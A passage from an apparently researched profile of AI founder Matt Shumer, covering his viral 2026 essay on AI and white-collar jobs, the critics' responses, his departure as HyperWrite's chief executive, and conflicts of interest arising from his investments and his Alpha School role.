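He concludes from this that the same will happen to law, finance, medicine and most other screen-based work, within one to five years according to people who build AI. He repeats a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in that period. He thinks retraining will not help as it did when factories automated, because AI will also be improving at whatever people retrain for.

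Shumer compares the present to February 2020, when a few people were worried about a virus, most thought they were overreacting, and three weeks later everyone's life had changed. He thinks AI is at the same "this seems overblown" stage of something much bigger than Covid. The comparison shows quite well how easily people ignore fast growth until it reaches them, but it is a poor guide to timing. A virus spreads without anyone choosing to adopt it, while a hospital or bank has to decide to use AI, connect it to its records and take responsibility for its mistakes. TBPN Digest's *Is something big happening?* (2026) makes a similar objection, that the effects of AI will arrive gradually and sector by sector.

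His advice is more modest than his forecast. He tells readers to pay $20 a month for a good model, try it on their real work and spend an hour a day experimenting. They should also save money, be careful about new debt and favour work that depends on trust, physical presence or a licence. Most of this is sensible even for someone who thinks the forecast is wrong. However, the advantage of starting early may not last long, and he concedes that it disappears once everyone has caught up.

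### The critics, and Shumer's replies

The best objection came from Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, in *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers*. Kahn thought that knowledge work would change enormously but doubted Shumer's timetable, arguing that software is unusually easy to check. Bad code often fails to run, and automated tests catch many other faults. An AI company can let a model practise on millions of programming problems and reward it whenever the tests pass. Legal arguments and treatment plans have no such test, so companies have to pay lawyers and doctors to judge the results, which is slow.

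Kahn supports this with GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. Human experts agreed with one another about the quality of AI work only 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. He infers that an automatic check might be wrong a third of the time. That goes too far, because the grader disagreed with experts only slightly more often than they disagreed with one another (34% of cases, compared with 29%). But his main point still holds, because a company has to decide whose judgement to trust before it removes the person who used to make that judgement.

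Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, called the essay "weaponized hype". He told Kahn that Shumer gave no data showing that AI could write whole complex apps without errors. He also complained that Shumer left out METR's success thresholds of 50% and 80%. This is a fair criticism, because a programmer can check the work of a tool that finishes a five-hour task half the time and still find it useful, but relying on it is dangerous for a client who can't check the result. Marcus also brought up Reflection 70B, which is a good reason to distrust Shumer's unsupported reports of what a model can do but has little bearing on METR's measurements, which other people made.

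Other critics pointed to his financial interest. Abram Brown of The Information wrote that the essay lacked credibility for this reason, and that invoking a pandemic was a strange way to make people want a product. Shumer said near the start that he had spent six years building an AI startup and investing in the field, so he was more open about his interests than he had been with Glaive. Fortune's version doesn't include the names of the companies he had invested in.

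Chilson and Frazier saw a contradiction in Shumer's saying that a few researchers held the future in their hands and then describing building apps that anyone could build. The two claims are compatible, because a few companies can control a technology that millions of people use. Their objection about fear was stronger. Shumer later said he had not meant to scare anyone, and they replied that an essay that opens with a deadly pandemic is bound to scare people.

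Shumer gave his fullest answers in the talk-show interview, where he said he had written the essay over Super Bowl weekend to explain AI to his parents because the explanations he could find were too technical or inaccurate. He also distinguished what AI can do from how quickly people will use it. His father is a lawyer, and Shumer thought AI could already do much of a junior associate's drafting and reviewing but would not argue in court for years. He thought partners might even do well while new lawyers struggled. This is a better forecast than the essay's warning that no field is immune. The essay mentions only briefly that the effects will take time to spread through the economy, and few readers probably remembered that after the part about Covid.

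Some readers dismissed the piece as AI-written. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* (2026) quotes one who called it "AI-generated word salad". Shumer said that he fed Claude years of essays about AI, talked through his own views for an hour and went back and forth with it for hours. He then wrote a first draft himself and used Claude again for criticism and wording. Megan McArdle of The Washington Post joked in reply that if word salad could persuade so many people, AI must be very disruptive. However, persuading people on X is much easier than doing their jobs.

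### How the forecast has held up

Shumer's claims about the speed of AI progress have held up well so far. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Todd had predicted that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. In February Shumer wrote that the debate over whether AI was "hitting a wall" had ended, and he was right. But Todd also found that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and Shumer took his timetable for AI's effect on jobs largely from them.

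The evidence on jobs is much less clear. In November 2026, Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* reported an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. The gap comes from people employers never hired, which fits Shumer's worry about junior lawyers, but the researchers name AI only as a possible cause. White-collar employment has been falling since April 2023, when AI could not do anything like the work Shumer describes, so something else must explain at least the early decline. The five years in Amodei's May 2025 prediction run until 2030, so it is too soon to say whether half of entry-level jobs will go.

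## Does Shumer still run HyperWrite, and what do the founders do now?

Shumer no longer runs HyperWrite. He stopped being chief executive between about mid-February and mid-May 2026, apparently without a public announcement, and OthersideAI does not seem to have named a successor. He now invests in young AI companies, gives paid talks and reviews new models on X. He has also done some kind of AI work for Alpha School, a network of private schools that teaches with AI software, and may still be doing it.

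### When did he stop being chief executive?

Fortune and articles collected in Ground News' *An AI Founder’s Viral 5,000 Word Post* still called Shumer chief executive when his essay spread in February. His talk-show interview on 11 February is consistent with that role. According to TBPN Digest, GPT-5.3 Codex had changed how he thought about hiring and product strategy, which mostly concern people running a company.

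By 13 May, the Harry Walker Agency was calling Shumer the former chief executive. A speakers' bureau has little reason to get this wrong, since a current chief executive is usually easier to sell to a conference. The agency's page also has a CNN clip with "HyperWrite AI CEO" in the title, but the title presumably dates from the broadcast. In early June, Digg's copy of Shumer's X profile listed the job as a past one.

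The main evidence against this is Shumer's own website, which still listed him as "founder & CEO at OthersideAI" on 28 June. But he had clearly not updated the text for months. In the same passage he said he had "lately" been pushing GPT-5 to its limits, and he had used the same sentence on 12 February, when he had already moved on to GPT-5.3 Codex.

This also makes the February copy of the website weak evidence that he was still in charge then. It seems unlikely that he left somewhat earlier, because he would have had to let Fortune get his job wrong while it was publishing his essay. But he could have, if journalists took his title from an old biography.

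Third-party profiles add little. In early June, Prometheus Root's profile of Shumer had "Former CEO" in the heading but "CEO" in the first sentence, probably because somebody had updated only the heading. Wyse, a software directory, still named him as chief executive that month, but directories are often slow to update.

It is also unclear why he left or whether he chose to. The essay had just brought him a national audience. Speaking and investing may have looked more attractive than running a small software company that competed with its own supplier, but this is only a guess.

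### Who runs OthersideAI now?

Kuperberg is the obvious candidate to be running HyperWrite now, because he is the only other founder who was still there in late 2023. He had also run its operations, and in April 2022 he took on a second role as an entrepreneur in residence at the LaunchPad, according to Syracuse University Libraries. In July 2025 his profile on Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts, still listed him as HyperWrite's co-founder. Shumer left months later, and there is no newer record of Kuperberg's job. He may be running the company, or he may have left too. Feldstein's current work is also unknown.

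HyperWrite is still on sale. Toolradar checked HyperWrite's pricing page on 2 November 2026 and found a free plan and a $19.99 monthly plan, the same price as the cheaper subscription in 2023. So somebody is keeping the service online and taking payments, but that doesn't need many people, and it doesn't show that the company is still doing much to develop the product.

OthersideAI probably has not been sold. Craft's *HyperWrite*, a company directory entry stored in June 2026, lists it as private and active, with headquarters in Melville. But the entry gives total funding as $2.6 million, which leaves out the $2.8 million round of March 2023, so it could easily have missed an unpublicized sale too.

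The advertising from Shumer's speakers' bureau is better evidence. The bureau advertises a talk on launching an AI company, with lessons on finding customers and surviving sudden competition, but doesn't mention a sale. A founder who had sold his company for a good price would normally put that in the first line. A small sale, or one that mainly moved the staff to another employer, would be easier to leave out.

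### Shumer Capital and its holdings

Shumer invests through Shumer Capital and as an angel, a private individual who puts money into startups. He was already investing before he left OthersideAI. Prometheus Root says he launched Shumer Capital after the February essay, but this is probably wrong, since his website listed it on 12 February in the same outdated passage about GPT-5.

On his website he says he invests at the pre-seed and seed stages in AI infrastructure, developer tools and "agent-native products", meaning products built around AI agents. Pre-seed funding comes before the seed round, often when a startup has little more than its founders and a prototype.

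Publicity also helps a company most at this stage, when a few thousand new users can determine whether it raises its next round. Shumer can provide that publicity, and he advertises it on his website next to his investments. This probably helps him get into deals otherwise closed to an investor of his size. He can also raise the value of his own shares by posting.

Prometheus Root calls Shumer a "GP", or general partner, the usual title for someone who manages a fund with other people's money. Neither that profile nor his website names an outside investor or gives the fund's size. Shumer Capital may be just a name he uses to invest his own money.

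TBPN Digest names five of his holdings: Etched, AgentRelay, AgentMail, SF Compute and Daytona. He called some of them "the rails" because they let models communicate and do things outside a chat window. Groq and OpenRouter are also listed among his holdings.

| Company | What it sells | What Shumer could say that would help it |
|---|---|---|
| Etched | Chips for running language models | Demand for AI will keep growing quickly |
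| Groq | Chips that run AI models fast | Speed matters, or Nvidia needs a rival |
| SF Compute | Time on clusters of AI chips | Startups need more computing power |
| Daytona | Isolated environments in which agents can run code | Agents can be left to write and test software |
| AgentMail | Email inboxes for AI agents | Agents can deal with people and companies |
| AgentRelay | Communication between AI agents | Several agents work better than one |
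| OpenRouter | Access to many companies' models through one API | A new model is worth trying |

The Groq stake is the most awkward. Groq was already a billion-dollar company in 2021, so Shumer is very unlikely to have invested at the seed stage and probably did so later, as an individual. It matters whether he invested before or after his viral post about the company, but the purchase date is not public.

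### Alpha School

In November 2026 Shumer's X profile read "Prev: CEO @HyperWriteAI | AI @AlphaSchool", which lists HyperWrite as a past job. It is unclear whether "Prev" also applies to Alpha School. People usually put their present job first, which suggests that it does. But a vertical bar usually separates items, so he may work at Alpha School now.

Other evidence doesn't settle whether the Alpha School job is current. In June, Prometheus Root listed Shumer Capital as his current work and did not mention Alpha School. If he joined the school after that, the job could be over only if he left within about five months. A current job is therefore slightly more likely, but he may have worked part-time for the schools earlier without anyone adding it to a profile.

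Alpha's students spend no more than two hours a day learning core subjects with AI software, according to Axios' *AI-powered Alpha Schools expands to 50 campuses* (2026). The company claims this reduces screen time and leaves more time for contact with other people. Tuition costs $45,000 to $75,000 a year. MacKenzie Price, the co-founder and chief executive, told Axios that the network would grow from a dozen campuses to roughly 50 in the 2026 school year.

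A company growing that fast would understandably want someone with Shumer's experience, but "AI" could mean that he was building software, advising the management or helping with publicity. Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?* describes one kind of AI work at Alpha. In it, Carl Hendrick, a senior learning scientist at Alpha, compares training models to teach with training a self-driving car. Hendrick specializes in how people learn, while Shumer has spent his career building products on top of language models, so their jobs were probably quite different.

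Researchers told Scientific American that the science behind this kind of teaching was far from settled. The fees make the teaching's effect harder to measure, because children whose parents can pay $45,000 a year tend to do well at most schools. Readers of Shumer's opinions on AI in education should therefore know that the company is or was his client or employer.

### Talks and Agent-S

The Harry Walker Agency offers four talks by Shumer. Besides the one on launching a company, they cover AI as a "teammate", where AI is creating value today, and how an "intelligence explosion" will change competition between companies. The agency promotes him mainly for the essay.

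The talk on where AI creates value, "From Hype to Infrastructure", is advertised as showing executives where expectations are "still outpacing reality". That is more cautious than the essay, and probably more useful to a company deciding what to buy. But the talk is also meant to cover what to prioritise as AI becomes "foundational infrastructure", and Shumer owns shares in companies that sell AI infrastructure. The talk's description does not mention these shares, so an organiser should ask him to tell the audience about them.

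Shumer also has a product called Agent-S. Judging by the name, it is another AI agent, which would continue the work he began with HyperWrite's Personal Assistant. If so, he has one more reason to want people to trust agents.

### What the investments mean for his reviews

Shumer still reviews new models before their public release. In November 2026 he reviewed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 after getting early access. None of his known holdings is in Anthropic or OpenAI, so he has no obvious financial reason to prefer one company's model to the other's. In the February interview he said that Codex was better than Claude for engineering but worse for prose. Readers can take his comparison more or less at face value, since he uses both a great deal.

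His general claims about what AI can now do call for more caution. Shumer said in the same interview that he had given GPT-5.3 Codex a full specification and told it to deploy the result without checking back, and that it did. This may well be true, but he has invested in companies that would benefit if developers concluded that they could leave agents to work alone. More developers would then need somewhere to run the code, computing power and perhaps an inbox for the agent, all of which these companies sell. They would benefit even if he had tested a Google model instead.

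Shumer was enthusiastic about agents years before these investments became public, and people often invest in what they already believe in, so his portfolio doesn't show that he exaggerates to make money. But it does give him less reason to look for tasks where a model failed, so it's worth checking whether his reviews include how many tasks he tried and how many went wrong.

The conflict is most direct when he recommends a startup by name. Shumer is fairly open about being an investor. He said so in the essay, discussed several holdings in the interview and has an investments section on his website. But a developer who sees one post praising Daytona may have read none of these. The same problem arose with Glaive in 2024. Only a disclosure in the post itself is sure to reach the people he is advising.

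The same applies to HyperWrite. Founders usually keep a large part of their shares when they step down, so Shumer probably still stands to gain if the company does well. Readers can't tell from the title "former CEO" whether he has sold his stake, though it may make him sound more independent than "CEO" would.
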